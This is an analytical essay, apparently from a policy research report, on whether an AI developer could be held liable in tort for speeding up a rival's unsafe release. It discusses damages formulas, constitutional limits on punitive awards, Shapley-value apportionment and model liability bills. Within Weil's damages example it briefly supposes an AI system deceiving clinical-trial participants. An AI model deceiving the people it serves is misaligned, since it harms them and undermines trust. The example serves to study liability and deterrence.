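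The closest exception involves prescription drugs. In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), Elizabeth Conte had taken a generic version of the stomach drug Reglan for nearly four years and developed a permanent movement disorder. She sued Wyeth, which made Reglan, though she had never taken its product. A California appeals court allowed the claim, holding that Wyeth owed a duty to patients who took either version. It reasoned that doctors foreseeably rely on a brand-name company's information when they prescribe a drug, and pharmacists often fill the prescription with a generic.

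The Supreme Court of California adopted this rule in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). A pregnant woman had taken a generic drug to prevent premature labour, and her twins allegedly suffered brain damage because the label carried no adequate warning. Novartis had sold its rights to the brand-name version about six years earlier. The justices held unanimously that a brand-name company can be liable for an inadequate warning that a generic company copies. By four votes to three, they also held that Novartis could be liable for its own old warning even after selling its rights to the drug.

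Most American courts have disagreed, following *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994). A baby had died after taking a generic version of the antihistamine Phenergan. The federal appeals court, applying Maryland law, held that making the brand-name company pay would "stretch the concept of foreseeability too far". The court also thought it unfair to charge a company for a competitor's product when the competitor had copied its work and kept the profits. Alabama's highest court allowed such claims, but the state's legislature overturned the rule in 2015. In 2018, Massachusetts allowed them only if the brand-name company was reckless.

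A patient suing Firm A would want to rely on *Conte* and *T.H.*, since both courts held a company answerable for a competitor's product. But those decisions depended on unusual features of drug regulation that have no equivalent in the race between A and B:

| | Brand-name and generic drugs | Firm A and Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law make the second company copy the first? | Yes, federal law generally requires the same warning | No, B chooses its own tests and launch date |
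| Who can fix the problem? | The brand-name company can strengthen the warning, but the generic company can't do so alone | B can test its own model for longer |
| Can the victim sue the second company? | Usually not for a bad warning, because federal law blocks the claim | Yes, in the ordinary way |
| What did the first company do wrong? | It gave doctors inadequate information | It released a model, perhaps a safe one |

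The most important difference is that the law required the generic manufacturer to copy Novartis's warning. Novartis could be almost certain that a bad warning would also appear on the generic label, whereas A can only predict what B will do, however strong the commercial pressure. The California court also stressed that the brand-name company was in the best position to improve the warning, but B is in the best position to test its own model. Even a judge who fully agreed with *T.H.* could therefore dismiss the case against A.

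The drug cases would be a much better fit if A had misled B about safety. Suppose A carelessly tests models of a certain kind and wrongly reports that they can't help anyone make a pathogen, knowing that smaller companies rely on its results instead of running their own tests. B skips the test, and someone uses B's model to make a toxin. The match isn't exact, because B is still free to ignore what A published. But A would have given out bad information that it knew others would rely on, which is close to what Wyeth allegedly did, and A's speed would be irrelevant.

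## Turning months of acceleration into a damages figure

If a court or legislature decides that Firm A is liable for Firm B's haste, someone has to calculate the damages. A jury can value the hospital patient's injury in the usual way. A near miss is much harder to value, because the plaintiff also wants punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, including the part of that risk A created by speeding up B.

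### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets one plaintiff's punitive damages, $S$, at

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

$N$ is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk the defendant took. The jury estimates $N$ as of the day the defendant trained or deployed the system, using what the defendant knew or should have known then.

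$C_P$ is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and $C_T$ is all the compensable harm that the conduct was expected to cause. The plaintiff's share is $C_P / C_T$. Weil thinks $C_T$ shouldn't be too hard to estimate. A company will presumably withdraw a system that has failed, so the jury mostly has to add up the harm already done.

The last two terms are elasticities. $E_P$ measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the company takes precautions against the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, $E_P$ is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by 10 percent, $E_P$ is 0.2. $E_A$ is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

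In Weil's clinical-trial example, $N$ is $2 billion. The 100 participants suffered equal harm in the same way, so the elasticities cancel out and each receives $20 million. Suppose instead that the system deceived only 50 of them, and the other 50 fell ill because someone stored the drug at the wrong temperature. Fixing the storage would do nothing about a deceptive AI system, so the elasticity is 1 for the deceived participants and 0 for the others, and the average is 0.5. The company would still pay $2 billion, but each deceived participant would receive $40 million and the others would receive no punitive damages.

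So the ratio of elasticities only divides the money among plaintiffs. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.1, the ratio would be 1 and the company would still owe all of $N$, even though preventing those injuries would hardly have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Weil adds a stricter condition in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the near miss would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Otherwise a company could prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk.

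### Precautions that would have slowed the rival

Weil doesn't divide $N$ by source, but a plaintiff who wants to include acceleration has to:

$$N = N_{\text{own}} + N_{\text{rivals}}.$$

The first part is the risk from A's own model, and the second is the risk A added by making its rivals hurry. The elasticity condition has to hold for each part separately, because a precaution can reduce one and leave the other unchanged.

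Suppose A tested its clinical-trial system for two months, but only a five-month pilot trial would have revealed the deception. Running that trial before release would have prevented the injuries and given B three more months without A's model to compete against. The plaintiff could then reasonably argue for including both parts.

But suppose the participants were injured because an engineer at A entered a wrong setting, which a colleague could have corrected in an afternoon. A would have released the corrected system on the same day, and B would have hurried just as much. The fault may bear on the risk from A's own model, but it has nothing to do with acceleration, so the award should exclude $N_{\text{rivals}}$.

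Many real cases would fall in between. A might have been able to run the same tests faster by hiring more people. If hiring would have cost $5 million and a month's delay would have cost $50 million in profit, hiring was the cheaper precaution, and it wouldn't have slowed B at all. A's lawyers will therefore look for a quick fix A could have made, and the plaintiff will need a test that would have delayed the release however many people worked on it. Even then, the delay would need to have relieved the pressure on B. If Firm C was about to release an equally good model, A could have waited three months without changing B's plans.

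Weil suggests estimating $N$ with model evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would use separate tests to estimate the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm gives a lower bound, since evaluators will miss some routes. This could work for $N_{\text{own}}$, but no test of A's model can show what B's managers will do, so the estimate of $N_{\text{rivals}}$ has to come from B's records, forecasts and economic models.

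### One month in Gan's model

The most convenient starting point is Gan's figure for the value of a month, which is 8.3 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 1.7 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These figures are amounts of hazard, so an expert has to convert them into probabilities.

Take 75 percent as the chance of catastrophe with A's release, and suppose that without it the labs would have arrived one month later. If $H$ is the cumulative hazard with the release and $v$ is the hazard that the extra month would have removed, the release added

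$$(1-e^{-H})-(1-e^{-(H-v)}) = e^{-H}(e^{v}-1)$$

to the probability. The term $e^{-H}$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Each of the three labs carries a third of the hazard, so $v$ is a third as large if only one of them moves.

| Labs arriving one month earlier | Added risk if the chance is 75% | Added risk if the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
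| All three | $0.25(e^{0.083}-1)$ = 2.2 points | $0.75(e^{0.017}-1)$ = 1.3 points |
| Only one | $0.25(e^{0.083/3}-1)$ = 0.7 points | $0.75(e^{0.017/3}-1)$ = 0.4 points |

The top row overstates A's effect on its competitors because A is one of the three labs. In the 75 percent case, the added risk is about 1.4 points if A's release brings B and C forward by a month each, and 0.7 points if it brings only B forward.

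Applying these figures to an AI model released today relies on the big assumption that a month gained now would last until the later takeoff period. Gan's estimate is for a month during takeoff, and Gan's risk model counts no danger before then.

The release would also have to shorten the takeoff period. It might instead move the whole period a month earlier, leaving the world one month less to prepare. Gan doesn't model this. If safety researchers would have learned as much in the lost month as in a month within the period, Gan's equations imply that the industry as a whole would face about 3 extra points of risk instead of 2.2. But researchers working on weaker models probably learn less that applies to the dangerous ones, so the true figure could be much lower.

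### From percentage points to dollars

Turning the added probability into money takes two more numbers, the share of the speed-up that lasts and the loss if the catastrophe happens:

$$N_{\text{rivals}} = \text{added probability} \times \text{share that lasts} \times \text{loss}.$$

If B releases one model a month early but reaches the dangerous stage only three days early, the share that lasts is about 0.1. For the loss, Weil agreed in the AXRP interview that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. If the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people, the loss is $80,000 trillion. With only B moving, and the whole month lasting,

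$$0.007 \times 1 \times \$80{,}000 \text{ trillion} = \$560 \text{ trillion}.$$

That is more than four times what the world economy produces in a year. In the 25 percent case it would be about $340 trillion.

Courts would not arrive at $80,000 trillion under existing law. In almost every state, damages for a death exclude the value of the life to the person who died, and close relatives sue for their own losses instead. Weil points out that if everyone died quickly and painlessly, the damages would logically be zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept this, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

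Nobody could pay anything close to $560 trillion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the United States covers nuclear power plant accidents. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The award against A would be about 41,000 times what the insurers and the industry would pay combined.

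A defence expert could reasonably argue for several discounts. Suppose the release moved B by a week instead of a month, only a tenth of the gain lasted, and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose also that there is only one chance in ten that Gan's model is roughly right, and that otherwise a month of delay is worth nothing. Then the figure is

$$\$560 \text{ trillion} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} = \$140 \text{ billion}.$$

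This amount is still 14 times the largest insurance policies Weil knew of, and enough to bankrupt most AI companies. If each life is valued at $10 million, any added chance of human extinction above one in 8 million amounts to more than $10 billion in expected damages.

Whether the added risk is 0.7 points or 0.07 therefore makes no difference to what A can pay. It matters much more whether the award should include acceleration at all. The figure can also be zero if B's lead disappeared before it mattered, or if nobody would have used the extra month to make AI safer. A judge should require the jury to decide those questions separately before it hears any dollar figures.

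An award this large also gives developer A little reason to become more careful. If A halves its effect on B, its bill falls from $560 trillion to $280 trillion, but it still goes bankrupt. Weil told AXRP about the same problem, saying that if a system had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the damages award itself would be too big.

The plaintiff's expert faces a further problem, because the same assumptions must be used for A's own model as for B's. In Gan's 75 percent case, A's own third of the hazard accounts for about 15 percentage points of risk, some 20 times as much as making B arrive a month early. On those numbers, damages for A's own model would already bankrupt it. Adding damages for acceleration changes the outcome only if $N_{\text{own}}$ is small, as in the clinical-trial example, where it would turn a $2 billion award into one that nobody could pay.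 The rule is meant to encourage care, but it would most affect companies whose own models were fairly safe.

### What the Constitution allows

Under current constitutional law, courts could award hardly any of this money. The main obstacle is the US Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal road accident, and his insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the $50,000 limit of his policy and assured the Campbells that their assets were safe. After a jury found Campbell liable for $185,849, the company's lawyer suggested that they put their house up for sale. State Farm eventually paid the whole sum, but the Campbells sued it for fraud, among other things, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

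The US Supreme Court overturned the punitive award 6–3. It considered how reprehensible the company's conduct was, and compared the award with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiffs and with the civil penalties for similar conduct. The justices refused to set a fixed limit, but said that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" to compensatory damages would be constitutional. A higher ratio may be acceptable if a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss, or if the injury is hard to detect. If the compensatory damages are substantial, the limit may be as low as one to one.

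Weil's clinical-trial award has a punitive-to-compensatory ratio of 200 to one, higher than the 145 to one that the justices rejected. With $10 million in compensatory damages for the participants, a nine-to-one limit would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil's formula requires. If the jury added $560 trillion for acceleration, the ratio would be 56 million to one, and the judge would still cut the award to $90 million or less. So as long as this limit applies, adding B's risk to the calculation might not increase the award.

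The decision also rejects some of the reasoning behind Weil's proposal. The Utah court had justified a large award by citing testimony that State Farm would be punished for at most one in every 50,000 of its misdeeds. The justices replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Weil's argument is similar to the Utah court's, since he wants one lawsuit to make up for others that nobody will be able to bring.

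The Campbells' experts had testified that the money State Farm saved through dishonesty could pressure other insurers to adopt the same tactics or could drive them out of business. This is very close to saying that A's conduct made B behave worse. The justices called the argument that drew on this testimony "unconvincing". A's lawyers would certainly quote that passage, although the justices were explaining why the Campbells couldn't use evidence about unrelated business practices and didn't decide whether harm through competitors could ever count.

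In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other smokers in Oregon had died. The majority reasoned that a company can't defend itself against strangers' claims, and that the jury would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. It added that potential harm can help to justify an award, but only potential harm to the plaintiff.

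Nearly all of the $560 trillion is potential harm to strangers. One plaintiff's part of it is

$$0.007 \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$70{,}000.$$

For the 100 trial participants together, that comes to $7 million. A could easily pay this, and it is less than the participants' compensatory damages. This is the only version of the calculation that produces a sensible number, but it still assumes that a court would treat a danger from B's model as potential harm caused by A. Also, the justices were describing how to check an award, not telling juries to add up expected losses.

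The plaintiff could still mention the danger to everyone else. The majority allowed juries to consider a grave risk to the public when deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, provided they don't punish the defendant directly for harming other people. The commentary *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction* calls this line "arguably contradictory", and jurors may well find it hard to follow. Strong evidence of acceleration might raise a punitive award from two times the compensatory damages to five or six times, but it couldn't support an award based on the value of all human life.

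Weil told AXRP that a statute might solve much of the constitutional problem by warning companies in advance. That would help because both decisions rely partly on a defendant's right to know how severe the penalty could be. But a warning doesn't give A a way to defend itself against strangers' claims, and a state legislature can't change the rule against punishing A for those claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many legislatures have instead capped punitive damages.

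### Objections to estimating the risk in court

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, made four objections to Weil's proposal, and each applies with more force to acceleration. The first is that the proposal uses punitive damages in an unprecedented way, which might violate due process and would require a change across all of tort law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised, and that courts couldn't make an exception for AI alone. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Charging A for a risk that also depended on B's decision would add a second novelty.

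Trout also doubts that courts will find enough injuries that are correlated with uninsurable risks. Weil agrees that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if near misses are unlikely, but he argues that the scheme doesn't need many of them, because companies will be careful as long as they expect one before a catastrophe. Damages for acceleration require a rarer kind of near miss, one that A could have avoided by waiting. If A's model never hurts anyone, there is no lawsuit in which a court could make A pay for the risk from B, however much A sped B up.

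The third objection is that courts' estimates will be ad hoc, vary widely and not use all the available information. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after a system has failed, when more is known. This is a good answer for A's own model, although Weil is careful about hindsight. The near miss can help experts choose which routes to catastrophe to examine, but it shouldn't raise their estimate of what A ought to have expected beforehand. The answer is much weaker for B's model, because a failure in A's clinical-trial system reveals almost nothing about how much testing B dropped.

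Weil also told AXRP that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as they aren't biased in one direction. Companies will then expect to pay about the right amount on average. But this doesn't work if awards exceed what the company can pay. Suppose A has $50 billion. If every jury awards $2 billion, A expects to pay $2 billion. If one jury in a hundred awards $200 billion and the rest award nothing, the average award is the same, but A can pay only $50 billion when it loses, so it expects to pay $500 million. Estimates of acceleration would be this erratic, because some juries would find no effect and others an effect worth trillions.

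A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that steeply increases punitive damages according to how many warning signs from a checklist the AI system had shown. Weil finds it fairly arbitrary but accepts that a legislature could write a better one into a statute. For acceleration, a modest fixed sum would probably deter companies better than an accurate estimate too large for them to pay.

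Trout's last objection is that punitive damages would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal", so they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety. Trout would have the government charge developers fees in advance. Weil's remedy is to require insurance, because an insurer would study the risk and charge a premium for it before anything went wrong.

Insurance is unlikely to put a price on acceleration, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurance depends largely on tort law and always struggles with harms that have no identifiable chain of causation. Weil and Arnold (2025) also warned, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they create if they aren't liable for them. Insurers therefore have no reason to charge A for B's haste unless a court would make A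 pay for it.

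## Dividing the same risk among several developers

Firm B dropped the tests, so B is the obvious company to hold liable for the added risk. Making Firm A pay as well will reduce the risk only if the threat of liability isn't enough to keep B careful.

### Whether the rival can pay

Suppose that after A's release, B could gain $5 million by rushing, but rushing would add $12 million of expected harm. If B must pay the full $12 million, it doesn't rush, because it would be $7 million worse off. A's release then adds no risk through B, so there is nothing to charge A for. But if B can pay only $2 million, it rushes and comes out $3 million ahead, while society as a whole loses $7 million.

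B will be careful if it expects to pay more than the $5 million it gains by rushing, even if it couldn't pay for all the harm. A company that could pay $6 million would therefore be just as careful here as one that could pay $12 million. But even a rich company may rush if its victims can't prove what went wrong. If they recover only a third of their losses, B expects to pay $4 million, so it rushes however much money it has.

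This reasoning fits two classic articles on the economics of tort law. *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability* (Shavell, 1980) argues that liability exists to improve conduct, so it should cover harm that the defendant's conduct changes. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) distinguishes accidents that both wrongdoers should have tried to prevent from those where care by either one is enough. In the second kind, it would place the loss on whichever wrongdoer could have prevented it at lower cost. Here that is B, which could have prevented $12 million of harm by giving up $5 million, whereas A would have had to hold back a model that may be worth far more.

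A court should therefore find out whether B can pay before spending much time on A. If B can't, Grady's idea of free radicals may also lend some support to the case against A.

Even then, it isn't obvious how much A should pay. B's victims are still owed $10 million, but A's release made society only $7 million worse off through B, because B's $5 million gain counts too. If the release was worth $8 million to A and its customers, it was worth making, but A would not have made it if it had to pay $10 million.

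A foreign rival may be out of reach even if it is rich, because an American judgment is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. That seems to strengthen the case for charging A, but charging A could backfire if it slows A down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a foreign follower. If the follower is ignored, a ceiling on the risk that the leader may take lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent, under one of the paper's two assumptions about when the danger ends. The follower's part of that risk grows from 13 to 47 percentage points. The paper models limits on development rather than damages, but damages large enough to slow A could have a similar effect.

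B could also be immune by statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced that February, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If B had published both, it would owe nothing for a catastrophe caused by haste that was careless but not reckless. The immunity seems to cover only harm from a developer's own model, so it might not protect A when B's model did the damage. It would be odd for a court to make A pay for that harm when the legislature had excused B.

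### When the gain comes from competitors

In the $5 million example, B's gain counts as a gain to society. But much of what a company earns by releasing early is business that its competitors lose. Suppose B gains $15 million by rushing, and $14 million of that is profit that A and Firm C would otherwise have made. B can pay for all $12 million of harm and still be $3 million ahead, so it rushes. Society gains $1 million in new value but suffers $12 million in harm. So making B fully liable doesn't necessarily stop the race, and A's release can add risk even if B pays every victim.

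Gan's formula for the racing hurdle indicates roughly how much pressure would remain. If liability made each of the three labs bear the losses that its hazard imposes on the other two, the hurdle would fall by two-thirds, from 8.3 percent a month to about 2.75 percent. That is still 11 times the hurdle under a common rule, because speed would still help a lab win the prize. The hurdle would fall much further if the labs also had to pay for everyone else's losses, but they couldn't afford to.

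A lawsuit against A is a poor way to remove the remaining pressure. Once B has paid its victims in full, they have no loss left to sue A for, and tort law gives A and C no remedy for customers they lose to honest competition.

### Two releases in the same month

So far, A's has been the only release that made B hurry. But leading companies release models so often that B will usually be reacting to several. B had planned six months of testing and did only two. Suppose Firm C released a strong model in the same month as A, and B's records show how it would have reacted to each release alone:

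| Releases that month | Months of testing by B | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Only A's | 5 | 1 |
| Only C's | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

If A had waited, B would have tested for five months instead of two, so A's release shortened B's testing by three months. C's release had the same effect. If a court holds each company responsible for its full marginal effect, meaning the difference its own release made given the other's, it holds them responsible for six lost months in total, when B lost only four.

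The court could instead add the releases one at a time. If it starts with A's, A is responsible for one month and C for three. If it starts with C's, the shares are reversed, just as the shares in Gan's explanation of racing depend on which cause is removed first. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids the choice by averaging over every possible order. Here each company's share is

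$$\frac{1+3}{2} = 2 \text{ months}.$$

If A released a week before C, a court that used the actual order of release would attribute only one month to A and three to C. That would be a strange result, because the plaintiff blames A for going first.

The charges for the hospital patient's injury depend on which month the dosing test was planned for. If it was month three, four or five, B would have run the test if either A or C had waited. Each release is then a factual cause of the whole injury, so full marginal charges count those three months twice. If it was month six, B would have dropped the test after either release alone, so A and C can each truthfully argue that waiting would have made no difference. If the court asks only whether the injury would have happened without each release, neither release is a cause, and nobody pays for that month.

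Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the standard example of this problem. Two campers carelessly leave their fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the Restatement (Third), each camper's carelessness is a factual cause, because it would be absurd to let both off. The Shapley value divides the loss equally between them. It would also divide the patient's loss equally between A and C, whichever month the test was planned for.

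### Counting the rival's own decision

The two-month shares leave out B, although B's managers decided to drop the tests. B would have lost no testing if it had refused to hurry, so its decision is a cause of all four months of lost testing. With B included, the Shapley value assigns 1⅔ months to B and 1⅙ each to A and C. A and C together would then bear 58 percent of the responsibility for B's decision.

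That seems clearly wrong, and it happens because the basic Shapley value takes no account of blame. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) lets a judge give more weight to whoever behaved worse, within limits. Each wrongdoer should pay at least for the harm it would have caused alone, and at most for the harm it added to what the others would have caused without it. If the court divides the four months only between A and C, each must be responsible for between one and three months. If A skipped its own tests and C didn't, the court might assign 2.5 months to A and 1.5 to C.

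Ferey and Dehez's main example is an English case, *Webb v. Barclays Bank* (2001). An employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal held that the doctors' negligence didn't end the bank's liability. It put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the loss from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay all of the first sum and 25 percent of the second, and the hospital trust had to pay the other 75 percent.

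The case is useful for dividing a loss between a company that creates a situation and one that responds badly to it. The patient could cite it to argue that A should pay perhaps a quarter of the loss. But the bank had injured its employee before the doctors saw her, whereas A had not harmed the patient before B decided. The bank was also plainly negligent, and A may not have been.

American juries can divide damages in much the same way. Under the Restatement (Third), they first separate the loss into parts according to who caused each one, then assign each responsible party a percentage of each part. Ferey and Dehez show that this two-step method matches a weighted version of the Shapley value. The patient's overdose is a single injury, so the jury would skip the first step and only assign percentages. An expert could offer the Shapley value as a starting point, as long as the jury understands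 that it measures causation and not fault.

The Shapley value is much harder to use with more releases. With two, an expert has to estimate three situations that never happened: neither release, only A's, and only C's. With ten, there are 1,023. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) gives a quick way to calculate similar weights when losses spread through a network, but the expert would still have to know how each developer affects the others. Since even the effect of one release is hard to measure, an expert who claims to have divided responsibility precisely among ten developers shouldn't be believed.

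### Why deterrence and compensation need different totals

Although full marginal charges add up to too much, they can be better for deterrence. Suppose each month of lost testing causes $10 million of expected harm, and releasing now instead of later is worth $25 million to society for each of A and C, all of which goes to the company that releases. The results for society are:

- neither releases now: $0
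- only one releases now: $25 million − $10 million = $15 million
- both release now: $50 million − $40 million = $10 million

It is best for one of them to wait. If each pays its Shapley share of $20 million when both release, each still makes $5 million by releasing, so neither waits. If each must pay for its full marginal effect of $30 million, a company that expects the other to release will wait. The larger charge works because it equals the harm the company would prevent by waiting.

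But if both release anyway, they pay $60 million for $40 million of harm. Compensation should stop at $40 million, because victims aren't supposed to profit from their injuries. Ferey and Dehez note that a legal system could separate what defendants pay from what victims receive, but they think this could be considered unfair, since defendants would pay for more harm than they caused. Shares that add up to the actual loss are therefore the natural choice in an ordinary damages suit.

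The conflict isn't always this sharp. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* found that Shapley shares can also give wrongdoers the best incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. If a group's conduct does more harm than good and its members pay for all of the harm, at least one of them must lose money and would do better by acting differently. For example, if releasing now were worth only $8 million to each company, both would wait under Shapley shares. Shapley shares fail in the $25 million example because both companies still profit after paying for all of the harm.

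### Joint, proportional and partial liability

Dividing responsibility doesn't settle who pays if one of the companies is bankrupt. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, all three companies were careless, and the jury assigns 70 percent to B, 20 percent to A and 10 percent to C. If all three can pay, A ends up paying $200,000 under either of the main American rules. But suppose B has nothing:

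| Rule | The patient receives | A pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1 million | Up to $900,000 |
| Proportional shares | $300,000 | $200,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect everything from A, and A can then recover only $100,000, from C. Some states would make C bear part of B's missing share. With proportional shares, often called several liability, the patient bears the part of the loss that B can't pay.

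According to *Joint Tortfeasors*, neither rule is always better, and which one deters better depends on how much the defendants can pay. One argument for joint liability, according to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, is that one wrongdoer can act as another's insurer. This makes sense for a company and its directors, since the company can supervise them. But A can't inspect B's test plans or order B to keep testing, and an agreement about when to release could raise antitrust problems. Proportional shares therefore seem fairer to A unless it acted in concert with B. But they are harsh on the patient, who had even less control over B.

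In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman argues for a third approach, under which a defendant is liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. The shares are based on probabilities. In an example from *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), two causes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of about 82 and 18 percent.

Under this approach, the defendants' shares needn't add up to the whole loss, because some causes aren't wrongful. If C had tested its model thoroughly and done nothing wrong, its 10 percent contribution might mean the patient recovers only $900,000, even if A and B could both pay. In return, the court would avoid having to decide whether B's decision was a superseding cause that relieves A of all liability, because that decision could reduce A's share without eliminating it. The approach is an attractive way to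 treat weak causal links, but it departs from the usual rule that a defendant is either fully liable or not liable at all. It could also encourage plaintiffs to sue every developer that contributed a few percent.

Sometimes it is unclear whether B reacted to A or to C. Suppose only one of them made B hurry, and there is a 60 percent chance that it was A. Under the ordinary standard of proof, A is liable for the whole share that falls on whoever hurried B, and C is liable for nothing. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) found that liability in proportion to the probability of causation leads to socially ideal behaviour. Under that rule, A would be liable for 60 percent of the share and C for 40 percent. The case with four lost months is different because both releases certainly contributed.

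### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

A legislature could write a rule for dividing liability into a statute. The strict liability bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would let a developer that paid for a catastrophe recover from the others in the model's "chain of development" according to their "proportionate causal contribution". A court would consider three things:

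- how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm
- how much each contributed to the way the model was set up for use
- how close each developer's actions were to the harm, in time and in function

The chain consists of developers that helped design, train, modify or release the harmful model or a predecessor. If A only made B hurry, A is outside the chain. The bill expressly rules out liability under it for anyone outside the chain, so neither the victims nor B could use it to make A pay.

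A would probably be in the chain even if B had only trained its model on the outputs of A's model without permission. If A had published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it would also be strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from models derived from them. In Weil's example, Meta publishes Llama 4, so it could be liable for a Chinese model built from Llama, but not for an unrelated OpenAI model released under competitive pressure.

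The bill applies only to very large harms, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Deaths from several models count together only if a single developer made or controlled those models. If A's models killed 60 people and B's killed another 60 in separate incidents, neither company would reach the threshold for deaths, even if each had made the other rush.

Tsalidis's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would be more useful to the hospital patient because it has no such threshold. It would treat frontier models as products and require courts to consider how well the developer had tested them. Liability would be joint and several across the "value chain", which includes developers, distributors and companies that use the model. When dividing the loss, a court would also consider who contributed to the defect and who had access to information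 about the model's risks. The hospital might have to pay if its use of B's model was a proximate cause of the overdose, but A would again be outside the chain.

Both bills preserve common-law claims, so the patient could still sue A for negligence. To make A liable by statute, a legislator would have to add competitors to the bill explicitly and write a different test for their shares. A new test would be needed because the existing ones mostly measure what each company contributed to the harmful model, and A contributed nothing to it.

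## Charging for speed or limiting it without a lawsuit

If courts won't hold Firm A responsible for Firm B's haste, a legislature could make developers pay for each other's disasters, put a standard charge on releases that tend to speed up competitors, or limit every developer's speed. None of these would require proof that a particular release changed what a particular rival did.

That is a big advantage, because developers often react to the race as a whole rather than to a single release. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were coming whether he took part or not. Musk may well have sped up because of his competitors, but no plaintiff could identify the release that changed his mind.

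### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. American insurers already have a similar obligation. When one fails, a state guaranty association collects money from the others to pay the claims of the failed insurer's customers.

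Suppose B's model causes $50 billion of damage and B has only $10 billion. The other developers owe the remaining $40 billion, in proportion to how risky each is. If A's share is half, A pays $20 billion, even if its release had no effect on B.

A therefore has to consider B before it releases anything. If A's managers believe that launching in March would raise the chance of B's disaster by one percentage point, the launch adds $200 million to A's expected payments. No jury has to estimate the acceleration effect, because A has a financial reason to estimate it accurately. Commissioning a forecast of B's reaction wouldn't increase A's payment under this scheme, because A's share doesn't depend on what it knew.

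A might respond by delaying the launch, but making B safer might be cheaper. Friedman expects developers to share tools for controlling their models, agree on safety practices and perhaps set up mutual insurance companies, as many large American law firms have done. A mutual could require B to share its test plans in return for full cover. A otherwise has no way to inspect those plans.

The scheme does not help the hospital patient, whose injury B can afford to pay for. It also depends on a court first holding B liable for the disaster. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely do so, the other developers will have little to fear.

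Measuring riskiness is a more awkward problem. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its AI revenue, which mostly measure size. B could drop half its tests and still owe the same amount, and a large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one. A regulator could add audit results to the formula, but it would then have to judge how safe each company is, which the scheme was supposed to leave largely to the companies.

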